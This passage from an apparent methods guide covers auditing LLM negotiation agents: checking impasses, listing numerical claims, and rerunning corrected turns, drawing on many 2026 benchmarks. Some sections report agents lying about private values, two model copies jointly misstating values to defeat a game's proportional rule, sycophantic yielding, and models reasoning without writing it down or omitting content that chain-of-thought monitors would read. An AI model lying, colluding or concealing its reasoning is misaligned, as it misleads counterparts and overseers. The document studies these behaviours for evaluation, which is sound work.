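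Another check needs no extra runs. Fish and colleagues measured how close each model's choice came to the best available trade-offs, where it couldn't improve revenue without increasing the pay gap. This measure agreed closely with the competence scores (R² = 0.87). In a negotiation over goods, a similar warning sign is a proposal that could be replaced by one that leaves both parties better off. This check doesn't work for dividing a fixed sum, because every division that uses all the money passes.

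### From solo answers to bargaining behaviour

An agent that passes a solo test may still get the same calculation wrong in a long conversation. GPT-4o mini, for example, made no wrong deals alone but made many in the six-party game described earlier. The evaluator can make the solo test more like the negotiation by using the same prompt and planning software, and by asking some of the questions after a dozen messages of harmless conversation.

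The answer to the fairness question may carry over even less well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) gave models 24 personas and measured their preferences with 15 standard tests from economics and psychology. Those preferences did not consistently predict how the models then played three games about shared resources and public goods.

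Abels and colleagues also warn that treating a model as a perfect maximiser risks mistaking its reasoning errors for preferences. Their method estimates the two together. One part of the method describes how much an agent values its own payoff, other players' payoffs, equality and the environment. Another allows for the agent planning only one step ahead, discounting the future, repeating its last move or choosing at random. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because the researchers assumed the list of possible errors. But the method predicted choices in new situations better than a version that assumed optimal planning.

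A model fitted to an agent's play in one game also predicted its play in the others with some success. The games were about contributing to a common good, so the result may not hold for bargaining. If it does, an evaluator should find out which rule an agent will follow by watching it negotiate in several scenarios with well-separated payoffs, and use the solo test mainly to find out which rules it can follow.

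## Checking whether there was an impasse at all

A negotiation can be recorded as "no agreement" for reasons other than the parties refusing each other's terms. There may have been no worthwhile deal, the software may have missed an agreement, the two sides may have written down different terms, or they may have run out of turns. The evaluator should check for these in that order before reading the reasoning behind either side's demands.

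### Whether any deal was possible

If no deal would leave both parties better off, walking away is the right decision. When A and B divide money, such a deal exists whenever the total exceeds the sum of their outside options. With $120 to share and outside options of $30 and $10, a deal is possible because the options add up to only $40. If A could get $112 elsewhere, the options would add up to $122, and A and B should walk away.

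With indivisible goods, comparing totals isn't enough to show that a deal could benefit both people. Suppose both outside options in the three-good example were 50. The highest total payoff is 120, which exceeds the outside options' total of 100, but it gives the first person 80 and the second 40, and no other allocation gives both more than 50. If they could transfer points, the first person could give the second 20, leaving each with 60. The code therefore has to search every outcome the instructions allow.

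In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such cases into TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a language model haggles over a price with a computer program. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller has a private minimum. In 600 of the 1,800 negotiations per model, the buyer's maximum is below the seller's minimum, so no price suits both. The benchmark scores these negotiations separately, by the share that still end in a deal. Twelve of the 13 models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus made one.

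Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3 per cent of the negotiations where a deal was possible and none of those where it was impossible. Pooling the two would give a deal rate of 66 per cent, and a reader who saw only that figure would wrongly conclude that the model failed a third of the time.

These results don't show that models reliably walk away when they negotiate with each other. The program never offers or accepts a price beyond its own limit, so a bad deal can happen only if the model breaks its own. When two models negotiate, either may give way, as many did in PieArena's screening. Correct outcomes can also hide mistakes, since GLM-5.1 sometimes went past its own limit in the no-deal cases, but none of those negotiations ended in a deal.

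Zhang and colleagues also log how the talks ended. Either side can accept an offer, and the talks fail if the model rejects, the program walks away, or the rounds run out. All three failures have a payoff of zero, so the payoffs alone can't distinguish them. The program walks away only when the model's current offer is beyond its limit. If it walks away when a deal was possible, the evaluator knows that the model was asking for too much at that point.

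*Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (Lee, 2026) shows how many recorded impasses this first check can remove. The study tested whether agents from different organisations could save money by replacing English with a shorter notation. The agents negotiated a purchase with five issues, and code checked all 1,440 possible contracts. In a third of the planned negotiations, no contract was acceptable to both sides. The table shows the results for GPT-5.4 nano paired with Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning turned off.

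| Language | Negotiations | Agreements | Out of turns | Impasse, no deal possible | Impasse, deal possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 1 | 52 | 26 | 39 |
| Notation the agents agreed on | 135 | 9 | 20 | 36 | 70 |
| Notation supplied in advance | 112 | 0 | 20 | 31 | 61 |

In English, 26 of the 65 declared impasses were correct because no deal was possible. Where a deal was possible, the impasse rate was 51 per cent in English (39 of 77), 78 per cent with the agreed notation (70 of 90) and 81 per cent with the supplied notation (61 of 75). The models were small and worked without reasoning on a task that was very hard for them, so these rates are weak evidence about stronger agents.

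Lee classes an outcome as correct if the agents reach an acceptable deal, or declare an impasse when no acceptable deal exists. Failing to find a deal that existed is a search failure. Agreeing to an unacceptable contract is a wrong deal, whether or not an acceptable one existed. A timeout counts as a search failure even if no deal was possible, so an evaluator counting impasses should exclude those cases.

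The share of correct outcomes is a poor measure of bargaining ability, because agents that always gave up would be correct a third of the time. With the agreed notation, 38 of 135 outcomes (28 per cent) were correct. Since 36 of those were justified impasses, only two of the nine agreements can have been acceptable to both sides, though all nine would have counted as successes in a simple tally of deals.

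### Agreements that the software missed

Software that reads free text can miss an agreement worded in an unexpected way. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, checked for this by hand. Agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, divided two goods, A and B, with 100 units of each. In the unstructured version they chatted freely, and the software recognised a deal only if an agent wrote ACCEPT on a line of its own. It recorded 27 deals in 30 runs, and the researchers read the other three transcripts.

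In one run, an agent had confirmed a split of 60 units of A and 40 of B but never used the required word. In another, the agent put ACCEPT on the same line as the terms. Both were real agreements. In the third, an agent added ACCEPT to its own counter-proposal, proposing and accepting at once, and described the terms as a "62/38 split", which the software couldn't read. The researchers attributed this to both model confusion and a format mismatch. They concluded that about 29 of the 30 runs had succeeded.

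An earlier run, using a parser that had more bugs, recorded a success rate of only 70 per cent for the model, compared with 93 per cent for Llama 4 Scout. The audit removed that gap, but the researchers don't report reading Llama 4 Scout's two failures, so the corrected figures can't show which model is more reliable. An evaluator who audits one model's failures should audit the others' too.

Reading a sample of the recorded agreements is also worthwhile. If the confused agent had put ACCEPT on its own line, the software might have recorded a deal on the previous offer, which the agent had just countered. In Lee's study, the agents accepted a shared notation in 121 of 135 negotiations but agreed on a contract in only nine. A parser that searched for any acceptance would have greatly overstated the number of deals.

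Parsers can also misread numbers. In an auction from the same study by Albayaydh and Zhao, the software took the first number in Llama 4 Scout's answer as its bid, even when that number only marked a step in its reasoning, so the model seemed to misstate what the item was worth to it. After the researchers fixed the parser and reran the auctions, the model bid its true value of 90 in all 30.

The log should include the payoffs as well as the conversation. Albayaydh and Zhao couldn't calculate how good the two missed agreements were because they hadn't recorded which set of valuations each run used.

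### Whether both sides accepted the same terms

One agent may announce an agreement that the other has not accepted. In PieArena, each agent therefore records the final terms separately. Zhu and colleagues count a deal only if the two records match on every issue and satisfy the scenario's fixed constraints. Otherwise each agent gets its outside option, as if it had walked away. Two agents that settled every issue but recorded different start dates would get the same payoffs as two that never came close to a deal.

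Suppose A records $70 for itself and $50 for B, while B records $60 each. Each record adds up to $120, so checking them separately won't reveal the conflict. The evaluator also has to add the shares that each party claims for itself, which total $130 here. The records should name the parties, too. If A writes "I get 70, you get 50" and B writes "I get 50, you get 70", they agree, but software that compares the first numbers will report a mismatch.

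A mismatch means the agents didn't agree, but it isn't evidence that they disagreed about fairness. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* makes a similar distinction in its labelling instructions, which reserve one label for agents with incompatible beliefs about the task and exclude from it ordinary conflicts, where both agents understand the situation but want the same scarce resources. Whether agents act on their agreements is a separate question, which the evaluator can examine later.

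An explicit acceptance step catches many mismatches during the talks. On the website where people negotiated with PieArena's agents, either side could propose a final deal by sending a special marker with the full terms. The other side confirmed by repeating the marker and the terms, or sent a different marker to report a misunderstanding. A third marker meant that no deal was possible. But the website ended the session as soon as someone reported a misunderstanding, so the two sides couldn't clear it up. An evaluator who wants to study disagreements over fairness should let the two sides keep talking after such a report.

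### Talks that ran out of turns

A timeout counts as an impasse if a deal was possible, but it doesn't show that either side refused one. In Lee's English negotiations, timeouts were almost as common as declared impasses, and their frequency depended heavily on the models. With the supplied notation, two copies of GPT-5.4 nano ran out of turns in 106 of 119 negotiations, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.7 Flash never did in 118. Lee acknowledges that the search-failure class doesn't separate poor searching from too few turns.

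The evaluator can test for an impasse by continuing the talks from the last message with a higher limit. The pattern of offers is also evidence. If A's demands fall from $80 to $76 to $73 while B's fall from $60 to $56 to $53, the excess over $120 shrinks from $20 to $12 to $6, and a few more turns would probably settle it. If the demands have stayed at $70 and $60 for five turns, extra time is less likely to help. Neither test is perfect, since agents may concede faster near a deadline and slow down when it moves.

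The last offer also needs a reply. In TERMS-Bench, the program can still accept an offer in the final round, although it can't make a new one. Without that rule, the software could record a failure even though an agent made an acceptable offer on the last turn.

### What a structured format fixes and breaks

Structured messages largely remove the need to interpret prose. In TERMS-Bench, the model chooses to offer, accept or reject, gives a price with any offer, and writes a separate message. An acceptance always refers to the counterpart's last price, whatever the message says. When Albayaydh and Zhao switched from free text to structured messages, both of their models reached a deal in all 30 runs. The structured agents also had more explicit negotiating instructions, which may have contributed.

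An agent can reach a deal and then fail to write it down in the required format. PieArena's output-validity score is the share of final records that follow the format without repair. Most models scored close to 100 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored 68.3 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 61.9 per cent. The two Claude models often added explanations to terms that were otherwise correct.

Both models still closed about 94 per cent of their negotiations. The deal rate evidently allows for faulty records to be repaired, unlike the validity score. If the software had rejected every faulty record, Claude Sonnet 4.5's deal rate would have fallen to roughly 58 per cent (0.94 × 0.619), and an evaluator might have described the model as an unusually stubborn negotiator.

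The format failures were also concentrated in the more complex exercises. Claude Sonnet 4.5's records were valid 86 per cent of the time when the agents negotiated only a price, but 50 per cent when they negotiated several issues. Models make arithmetic errors in the same exercises, so an evaluator could easily confuse the two kinds of error.

Small models can have more trouble with an unfamiliar format. In Lee's pilot, Mistral Small followed the supplied notation in only 11 per cent of the messages that should have used it, which was one reason Lee left the model out of the main study. But correct formatting doesn't guarantee a deal. GPT-5.4 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the notation more than 99 per cent of the time but reached no agreements in 112 attempts.

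Albayaydh and Zhao had a similar failure. When three agents had to divide five tasks using strictly formatted messages, only one of 24 runs succeeded. The researchers hadn't saved the transcripts, so they couldn't tell whether the format, the six-round limit or the bargaining itself was responsible.

A sensible compromise is to let agents write freely but submit their offers and acceptances in separate fields. The software can remove stray text around a readable offer but should never guess at missing terms. It should return an unreadable message to its sender without using up a turn, and save the original so the evaluator can check any repair.

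### How the count shrinks

Suppose an evaluator runs 200 negotiations, 40 of which have no deal that would benefit both sides. The software records 80 as ending without agreement, an apparent impasse rate of 40 per cent.

| Check | Failures removed | Failures left |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 80 |
| No deal could benefit both sides | 36 | 44 |
| The software missed an agreement | 12 | 32 |
| The two sides recorded different terms | 6 | 26 |
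| The talks ran out of turns but succeeded when given more | 8 | 18 |

The remaining 18 failures are 11 per cent of the 160 negotiations in which a deal was possible. More than one check would catch some failures, such as a negotiation that had no possible deal and also ran out of turns, so changing the order of the checks would change the counts in the middle rows but not the final 18.

The other four negotiations with no worthwhile deal ended in agreement. The software counted them among its 120 successes, although at least one side gained nothing by agreeing.

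## Auditing the calculations in the transcript

The checks so far leave the evaluator with confirmed impasses, such as the 18 in the last table. A demand in any of them may still rest on a wrong figure. To find out, the evaluator checks every number the agents used:

1. List each numerical claim, with its speaker, its turn, the quantity it describes and the exact words.
2. Recompute the quantity from the true payoffs, and again from the figures the speaker had already stated.
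3. Mark the first wrong figure.
4. Test whether the speaker's demand follows from that figure.
5. Compare the demand with the reference answer for the fairness rule the speaker names.

The second calculation in step 2 distinguishes a new error from one the speaker carried forward. For example, an agent that misreads one figure may state five wrong numbers even if it does all the later arithmetic correctly.

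The list of claims should include those without digits, such as "twice as much" or "half". It should record demands such as "I want $60" separately from claims such as "equal gains would give me $60", because only claims can be true or false. The evaluator should check guesses only against what the agent had been told.

### A six-turn example

A and B again share $120. Their outside options are $30 and $10, their contributions are $40 and $20, and both know all of these figures. In this constructed dialogue, A first proposes $70 for itself and $50 for B, which gives each a gain of $40 over no deal. B agrees that equal gains are fair, but says that each of them would get $10 without a deal. On that basis the surplus is $100, each gains $50, and B's share is $60.

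A objects that it has more to lose, and adds that it put in $40 of the $50 they invested. B replies that A did contribute twice as much, but that $60 each would still give A a gain of $50. A then offers B $52 and points out that B would gain $42. B answers that $52 is $8 short of an even share, insists on $60, and the talks end.

| Turn | Speaker | Quantity | Claimed | From the speaker's earlier figures | True |
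|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Total to share | $120 | – | $120 |
| 1 | A | Each party's gain at $70 and $50 | $40 | – | $40 |
| 2 | B | A's outside option | **$10** | – | **$30** |
| 2 | B | B's outside option | $10 | – | $10 |
| 2 | B | Surplus | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| 2 | B | Each party's gain if gains are equal | $50 | $50 | $40 |
| 2 | B | B's share if gains are equal | $60 | $60 | $50 |
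| 3 | A | A's contribution | $40 | – | $40 |
| 3 | A | Total contributions | $50 | – | $60 |
| 4 | B | A's contribution compared with B's | Twice | – | Twice |
| 4 | B | A's gain at $60 each | $50 | $50 | $30 |
| 5 | A | B's gain at $52 | $42 | – | $42 |
| 6 | B | Gap between $52 and an even share | $8 | $8 | $8 |

Six of the 13 claims are wrong, and five of those are B's. But B made only one independent error, when it gave A's outside option as $10. Its other four wrong figures follow correctly from that one.

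The evaluator tests whether the misreading also explains B's demand by putting B's own figures into the rule B named. That rule, equal gains, gives B its outside option plus half the surplus. With B's figures, this is 10 + (120 − 10 − 10) / 2 = $60, which is what B asked for. With the true figures, it is 10 + (120 − 30 − 10) / 2 = $50, the reference answer, so the misreading accounts for the whole $10 difference.

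A also wrongly said that the contributions added up to $50. An equal-gains split doesn't depend on contributions, so this mistake didn't affect A's demand for $70. An auditor who recorded only whether each agent had made an error would blame both.

A's later offer leaves it with $68, which matches none of the reference answers, but this is a concession, not a miscalculation. The evaluator should compare the reference answer with the first demand that the speaker justifies, and treat later changes as haggling unless the speaker gives a new reason for them.

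B's second turn suggests a misreading, though someone who read only the last message, where B asks for "an even share", would probably conclude that B believes in an equal split. If B had said in the second turn that A would get $30 without a deal, but that they should divide the money evenly anyway, all of B's figures would have been right. Its $60 would have matched the reference answer for the rule it named, as it would in a normative disagreement.

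If B had asked for $65, the misreading would explain $60, and the evaluator should record the other $5 as unexplained. B might have added it to leave room to concede. If B had named no rule, the evaluator would have to try B's figures in every formula, and a match could easily be chance.

### Whether stated figures drive the demand

An agent may also state a figure and then not use it. Cui and Lin tested for this in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), using transcripts of the camping game described earlier. They trained a small model to write down, at each turn, a probability for each of the six possible orders of the other camper's priorities. Code then calculated the action that best suited those probabilities and compared it with the model's action on 181 turns.

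| Model's leading guess about the other camper | Action fits the model's stated beliefs | Action doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49 | 67 |
| Wrong | 27 | 38 |

The action fitted the stated beliefs about 42 per cent of the time, whether the leading guess was right or wrong. This probably understates how much the model used its beliefs, because the code assumed that the model was maximising the two campers' combined points. A model that used the same beliefs to get more for itself would also have looked inconsistent. Even so, a wrong figure in the transcript doesn't establish that the demand came from it, so the evaluator needs step 4. The evaluator also needs a rerun to find out whether the dispute would have ended without the error.

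### Why a model should extract and code should compute

Agents can express the same figure in many ways, so a language model is better than code at extracting the claims. Code should do the arithmetic, because a judge model could make the same kind of mistake as the agents it is checking.

A comparison in *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) supports this division of labour. The benchmark tests voice agents that answer calls to an electricity company. Before the main run, a code checker and two language models each ran the same 744 checks from 97 calls. GPT-5.6-Terra agreed with the code on 99.1 per cent of the checks and GPT-5.6-Luna on 98.9 per cent. The models disagreed with the code 15 times in total, and a review found that the model was right in 7 of these cases and the code in 8.

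All of the code's errors came from interpreting speech, such as misreading spoken postal codes or confusing the number of payments with the number of months. The models missed evidence or gave verdicts that contradicted the words they had quoted. The code and the models agreed on all 151 checks that only tested whether an agent had used a particular tool. As Meyer and colleagues point out, agreement between two fallible methods doesn't prove that either is accurate, since both could make the same mistake.

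The models did better with narrow questions. Their verdict on the whole call matched the code's in 76 of 88 cases when they judged broader requirements written in prose, and in 85 when they had explicit checks and the relevant evidence for each. The researchers changed the questions and the evidence together, so either could have caused the improvement. For a negotiation, "What figure does B give for A's outside option, and in which turn?" is a better question than "Did B make a mistake?"

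The extracting model shouldn't see the true payoffs, or it might silently correct B's $10 to $30. It should quote the words containing each figure, so that code can confirm they appear in the transcript. It also needs the earlier turns, because an offer such as "the same as before, but $2 more" doesn't state the full amount.

A person should then check every error that the software reports, because a false report could cause a real normative disagreement to be misclassified as an apparent impasse. In the main run, Meyer and colleagues investigated 116 verdicts that they suspected were wrong. They found that the judge model had wrongly failed 43 calls and wrongly passed one. One common cause was that the judge sometimes applied tolerances incorrectly. Because they chose suspicious cases, these counts don't give an overall error rate. With 18 transcripts, checking them all by hand is practical.

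The evaluator shouldn't take a counterpart's silence as confirmation of a figure either. In the same benchmark, the simulated callers believed they had achieved their goal in 2,072 calls, but 54 per cent of those calls failed the checks. A caller could hear an agent say it had recorded a payment but couldn't see whether it had. In the $120 example, A knew its own outside option and still didn't challenge B's figure of $10.

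### Numbers are easier to label than motives

An audit that records amounts is more reliable than one that infers the agents' intentions. *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) provides a direct comparison. In its 1,049 games, one agent tries to raise money from another that holds $100. A judge model reads each of the holder's replies and records any dollar amount the holder commits, and code tracks the balance.

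On 60 randomly chosen replies, the judge's amounts differed from those of human annotators by $0.22 on average, while two annotators differed from each other by $0.10. The judge did much worse at naming the type of transaction, such as a donation. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with people was 0.25, compared with 0.86 between the two annotators. In 53 per cent of the cases where the judge labelled a donation and a person did not, the recorded amount was zero because the judge had counted an intention to give as a donation.

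The gap is smaller than these figures suggest, because the 0.25 comes from a sample of 300 replies in which the researchers deliberately included many hard cases. The judge's amounts were also less accurate on that sample, with an average error of $2.41. Sadab and colleagues found that these errors varied with the model holding the money, perhaps because some models state their commitments less plainly. An evaluator comparing models should therefore check the extraction separately for each one.

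Lies are even harder to label. In PieArena, code can check exactly whether an agent calculated its payoff correctly, but Zhu and colleagues needed judge models to count lies. Agreement among the eight judges was only 0.33, again on a scale where 1 is perfect. People also found the task difficult, with a correlation of 0.64 between two annotators' counts. The best judge, GPT-5, had a correlation of 0.755 with the annotators' average, while three of the eight were below 0.25. A claim about how often an agent lies may therefore depend heavily on the choice of judge.

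Code also has trouble identifying attitudes. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) used written rules to score several tasks. In a sales task, the rules compared a seller's answers with the product's true specifications, and they matched a human's labels in all 30 samples. In a committee task, another set of rules, meant to identify which candidates a speaker was favouring, matched in only 20 of 26 samples, so the researchers dropped it. An evaluator should keep labels such as "bluffing" or "principled" separate from the table of figures, and have people check a sample of those labels.

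### Telling an error from a lie

The table of claims would look the same whether B made a mistake about A's outside option or knew it was $30 and said $10 to justify asking for more. PieArena's judge uses a fixed rule that counts a statement as a lie if the speaker invents a fact, misstates its own outside option or limits, or misstates the rules of the exercise. It doesn't count a party's calculation of its own value as a lie, even when the result is wrong.

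The judge does not count wrong sums as lies, which keeps bad arithmetic from looking like dishonesty. In the multi-issue exercises, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1 both told about one lie for every three messages, although GPT-5.2 always calculated its payoff correctly and GPT-4.1 almost never did. Grok-4 and Grok-3 told fewer than one lie for every 12 messages, with a similar gap in accuracy between them. If wrong sums had counted as lies, GPT-4.1 would have looked much less honest than the more accurate GPT-5.2, and Grok-3 much less honest than the more accurate Grok-4.

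But the rule misses sums that the speaker misstates on purpose. Suppose $60 would give B a gain of $50, but B claims a gain of only $20 to mislead A. The judge would let this pass because it is a statement about B's own value.

The rule can also count an honest mistake as a lie, because it doesn't depend on what the speaker believed. B would also have arrived at $60 if it had misread its own outside option as $30. Stating the $30 would count as a lie, because it misstates B's own outside option. The $10 misreading is equally innocent, but stating it probably wouldn't count as a lie, because it is about A.

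To judge what the speaker believed, the evaluator can compare its private reasoning with what it told the counterpart:

| Figure in private reasoning | Figure in the message | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Strategy |
| Wrong | The same wrong figure | Error |
| Wrong | A different wrong figure | Possibly both |
| Wrong | Right | A slip that the agent corrected or never used |
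| None | Wrong | Unknown |

If B puts A's outside option at $30 in its reasoning but $10 in its message, B is probably bluffing. If B writes $10 in both, it probably misread the figure. A single mismatch isn't conclusive, since an agent can miscopy a number from its notes, but mismatches that recur and always favour the speaker are unlikely to be accidental. The evaluator should look for this pattern in successful negotiations as well as failed ones, because self-serving slips are over-represented in the failures.

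This comparison works only if the evaluator knows which text the counterpart saw. Software sometimes shows private notes to the counterpart by mistake, as happened in one of the benchmarks above, and agents sometimes include their planning in their messages.

### When the stated values set the split

A bargaining game from Zaman, Nordby and Heiding shows why even a provably false number needs interpretation. Two copies of a model divide 100 tokens. Each has a private true value, and after three rounds of discussion each commits to a stated value. The software then splits the tokens in proportion to the stated values, so an agent that states *s* when its partner states *t* gets 100 × *s* / (*s* + *t*) tokens. Code records a lie if an agent's stated value is more than 10 per cent above its true value.

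In one published transcript, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 had true values of 1 and 80. If both had reported these values, the first would have received about 1.2 tokens. Instead, both stated 80 and got 50 tokens each, and the code correctly recorded that the first agent had overstated its value by 79.

The two agents had openly discussed stating matching numbers to get a 50/50 split, though someone who saw only the numbers would think the first agent had cheated its partner. The first agent suggested 1 and then 10, admitting that its true value was below 10. Its partner refused to state anything untrue about itself and proposed 80 for both. The first agent's stated value was false, but its partner knew that and had asked for it. They had agreed on an equal split in a game designed to produce a proportional one.

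To test whether false values were deliberate, the researchers also told the agents that misstating a value carried an expected penalty of 0, 80 or 250 points. At 250 points, an agent could never gain by lying. A penalty should discourage deliberate lies much more than mistakes, although it might also make an agent check its figures. The five reasoning models almost stopped overstating their values at the highest penalty, so most of their false values were probably deliberate.

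Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning, hardly responded to the fine. Zaman and colleagues think it wasn't weighing the fine against the reward. That would explain the weak response, but it doesn't show whether Llama's false values were mistakes.

The size of a false value can also help distinguish lies from slips. When Gemini 3.1 Pro lied, it always overstated its value by more than 200 points, and some models' stated values reached the software's limit of a trillion. No true value was above 100, so these can't be slips. Only 6 per cent of Claude's lies and 1 per cent of Llama's were that large. Smaller overstatements are ambiguous, particularly because many of the true values were 1, 2 or 3. An agent that states 4 instead of 3 is only one point out but exceeds the 10 per cent threshold.

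### When the reasoning is missing or misleading

Private reasoning is useful evidence only if the agent writes down the calculation it actually used. Recent models can do more reasoning without writing it down. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

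One of the institute's tests gave models mathematics problems without letting them write out their working. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the previous best. Dividing $120 is far easier than these problems, so a current model could work out the Nash split, or decide to misstate it, without leaving any trace in its written reasoning.

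The same tests found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures for how often models do this without instructions. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that better pretraining improves reasoning without written steps, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what its written reasoning shows. The problem is therefore likely to grow as models become more capable.

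If a weaker model doesn't show its calculations, that may itself be a warning sign, as GPT-4's totals in the camping game showed. A small model that gives a figure without any calculation may well have guessed it.

Written reasoning can also be misleading. Sadab and colleagues made every agent write private reasoning before each message. Holders whose reasoning contained more words associated with compliance gave away more money, with a correlation of 0.75 across the 15 agents. But the list included words for giving itself, so the model may partly have been writing down a decision it had already made. Similarly, B may have settled on $60 before writing down a reason.

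The evaluator can reduce the uncertainty by requiring each agent to submit the figures behind its offer in separate fields that the counterpart can't see. For the $120 problem, the fields would hold both outside options, the surplus and the name of the rule. Code can then check the entries without interpreting prose. Filling in the fields may make an agent more careful, so some negotiations should run without them. The fields also don't guarantee that an agent reports the figures it actually used.

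If an agent makes a demand without showing its calculations, the evaluator should record the cause as unknown and consult the solo test. An agent that reliably computed the Nash split in the solo test is less likely to have miscalculated it in the negotiation.

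## Correcting the error and rerunning the negotiation

In the six-turn example, B's misreading of A's outside option explains its demand for $60 but may not explain the impasse. Even with the right figure, B might have asked for $60 because it thought an even division was fair. To check this, the correction test restarts the negotiation from the turn with the first wrong figure, supplies the right one and lets both agents continue.

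### Restarting from the first wrong figure

Researchers already run this kind of test on agents that work alone. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, studied agents that handle refunds, recalls and stock for a simulated online retailer. When an agent fails a task, the software restores the exact state before one step, replaces that step with an action that another model proposes, and has the original agent continue from there in five separate runs. It also replays the agent's own action five times from the same point. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the success rate with the original action.

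The subtraction matters because agents sometimes succeed on another attempt without help. Canale and Soulis started with 78 failures on tasks that the agent had failed at least twice in three attempts. They dropped 16 of them because the agent succeeded in at least two of the five unchanged replays.

In the $120 example, the software restores the conversation to the point just after A's opening message and returns B's reply to B as an unsent draft. B also receives a private note with the correction, that A's outside option is $30, not $10, and a request to revise the draft. A sees only the revised message, and both agents continue from there.

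The note should contain only the figure. Adding that equal gains would leave B with $50 would make B's decision for it. Canale and Soulis guard against a similar problem by deleting any explanation that comes with a replacement action, so the model proposing the action can't pass advice to the agent.

Another option is to have a model rewrite the faulty message. *MASIF* (2026), a study of failures in multi-agent systems, does this with a prompt to keep the agent's style, fix only the identified error and not anticipate later steps. In a negotiation, however, the rewriting model would have to decide whether B's demand should change along with the figure, which is what the test is meant to measure, so it is better to let B write the message.

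The counterpart must also be free to respond differently. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's recorded messages. This method isolates the effect of one reply, but in this negotiation A would still object to a $60 demand that B no longer makes.

Correcting the error late is a weaker test. When Canale and Soulis forced a strong model to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points. In the $120 example, B is asking for "an even share" by the sixth turn and may keep doing so after the figure is corrected. If the correction settles the dispute at the second turn but not at the sixth, B's demand probably began as a mistake and became a position it defends during the conversation.

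Sometimes both agents' errors contribute to a dispute. Suppose both want equal gains, but A misreads B's outside option as zero and asks for $75, while B misreads A's as $10 and asks for $60. Correcting only A leaves demands of $70 and $60, and correcting only B leaves $75 and $50. Both pairs add up to more than the $120 available, so an evaluator who tested only one correction at a time would wrongly conclude that neither error mattered. Correcting both gives $70 and $50, which resolves the dispute. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such cases with Shapley values, which average the effect of each correction over every order in which the evaluator could make them. In this example, each error would get half the credit.

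### What each rerun isolates

A corrected rerun can end in agreement for reasons that have nothing to do with the figure. The evaluator therefore needs several versions:

| Rerun | What changes | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Nothing, so B's original message stands | Talks that would settle on another attempt |
| Irrelevant correction | A note corrects a figure that doesn't affect the split | Agents that yield whenever someone tells them they are wrong |
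| Corrected figure | A note corrects A's outside option | The effect of the error, after subtracting the irrelevant correction |
| Calculator for both sides | Both agents can use an arithmetic tool | Mistakes in calculation, including any that the audit missed |
| Full sight of both payoffs | Both agents see all the payoffs and outside options | Missing information and wrong guesses |

The irrelevant correction is necessary because models trained on human feedback tend to agree with whoever they are talking to, which is known as sycophancy. Albayaydh and Zhao suggest that sycophancy could make negotiating agents concede too early, though they didn't test this. A sycophantic agent might give up its $60 demand after any note that points out a mistake.

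Both notes should have the same wording and arrive at the same turn. One could correct A's outside option from $10 to $30, and the other could correct the project's start from March to May. If B's draft contains no harmless mistake, the evaluator can add one, but should then use the altered draft in the unchanged rerun too. A mistake about contributions is a poor choice, because correcting it might prompt B to switch to a proportional split.

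A calculator doesn't help an agent that has misread its instructions. If B enters $10 as A's outside option, the calculator will still return $60. So if the corrected figure settles a dispute and the calculator doesn't, B probably misread the figure rather than miscalculated. The tool should only evaluate the expressions that agents type in, because one that displayed each party's gain over its outside option would remind the agents to count outside options and might steer them towards equal gains.

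Full sight is mainly useful when payoffs are private. It adds no information in the $120 example, where both agents have all the figures from the start. It is also the least precise of the five versions, because it corrects wrong guesses but also shows each agent how little the other would accept.

Suppose an evaluator has 60 impasses that each contain a wrong figure, and runs three of the versions once for each impasse:

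| Rerun | Impasses settled | Increase | Explanation of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 15 | 15 | They settle on another attempt |
| Irrelevant correction | 21 | 6 | The agent yields to any correction |
| Corrected figure | 45 | 24 | The error itself caused the impasse |

The correction settles 45 of the 60 impasses (75 per cent), but the evaluator should attribute only 45 − 21 = 24 of the 60 (40 per cent) to the error. No further subtraction is needed, because the 21 already include talks that would have settled anyway. The 15 impasses that remain after the correction may be normative disagreements.

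If the reruns are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 40 per cent runs from about 24 to 56 per cent. The increase of 6 could easily be chance. The totals also don't show which 24 impasses the error caused. To find out, the evaluator has to rerun each version of each impasse several times, perhaps five, as Canale and Soulis did. An impasse that settles in all five corrected reruns but in only one of five with the irrelevant correction probably came from the error.

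The evaluator should also check the terms of the agreement. If the corrected agents agree on $70 and $50, they have reached the equal-gains answer. If they agree on $65 and $55, they may have compromised without either accepting the other's calculation.

Correcting an error can also create a dispute. Suppose A follows the Nash rule but leaves out the outside options, while B believes in an equal split. Both ask for $60, so they agree. With the correct calculation, A would ask for $70 and the talks might fail. An evaluator who reruns only the failures will miss these disagreements, so the sample should include some successful negotiations that contain errors.

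### Showing agents each other's projects

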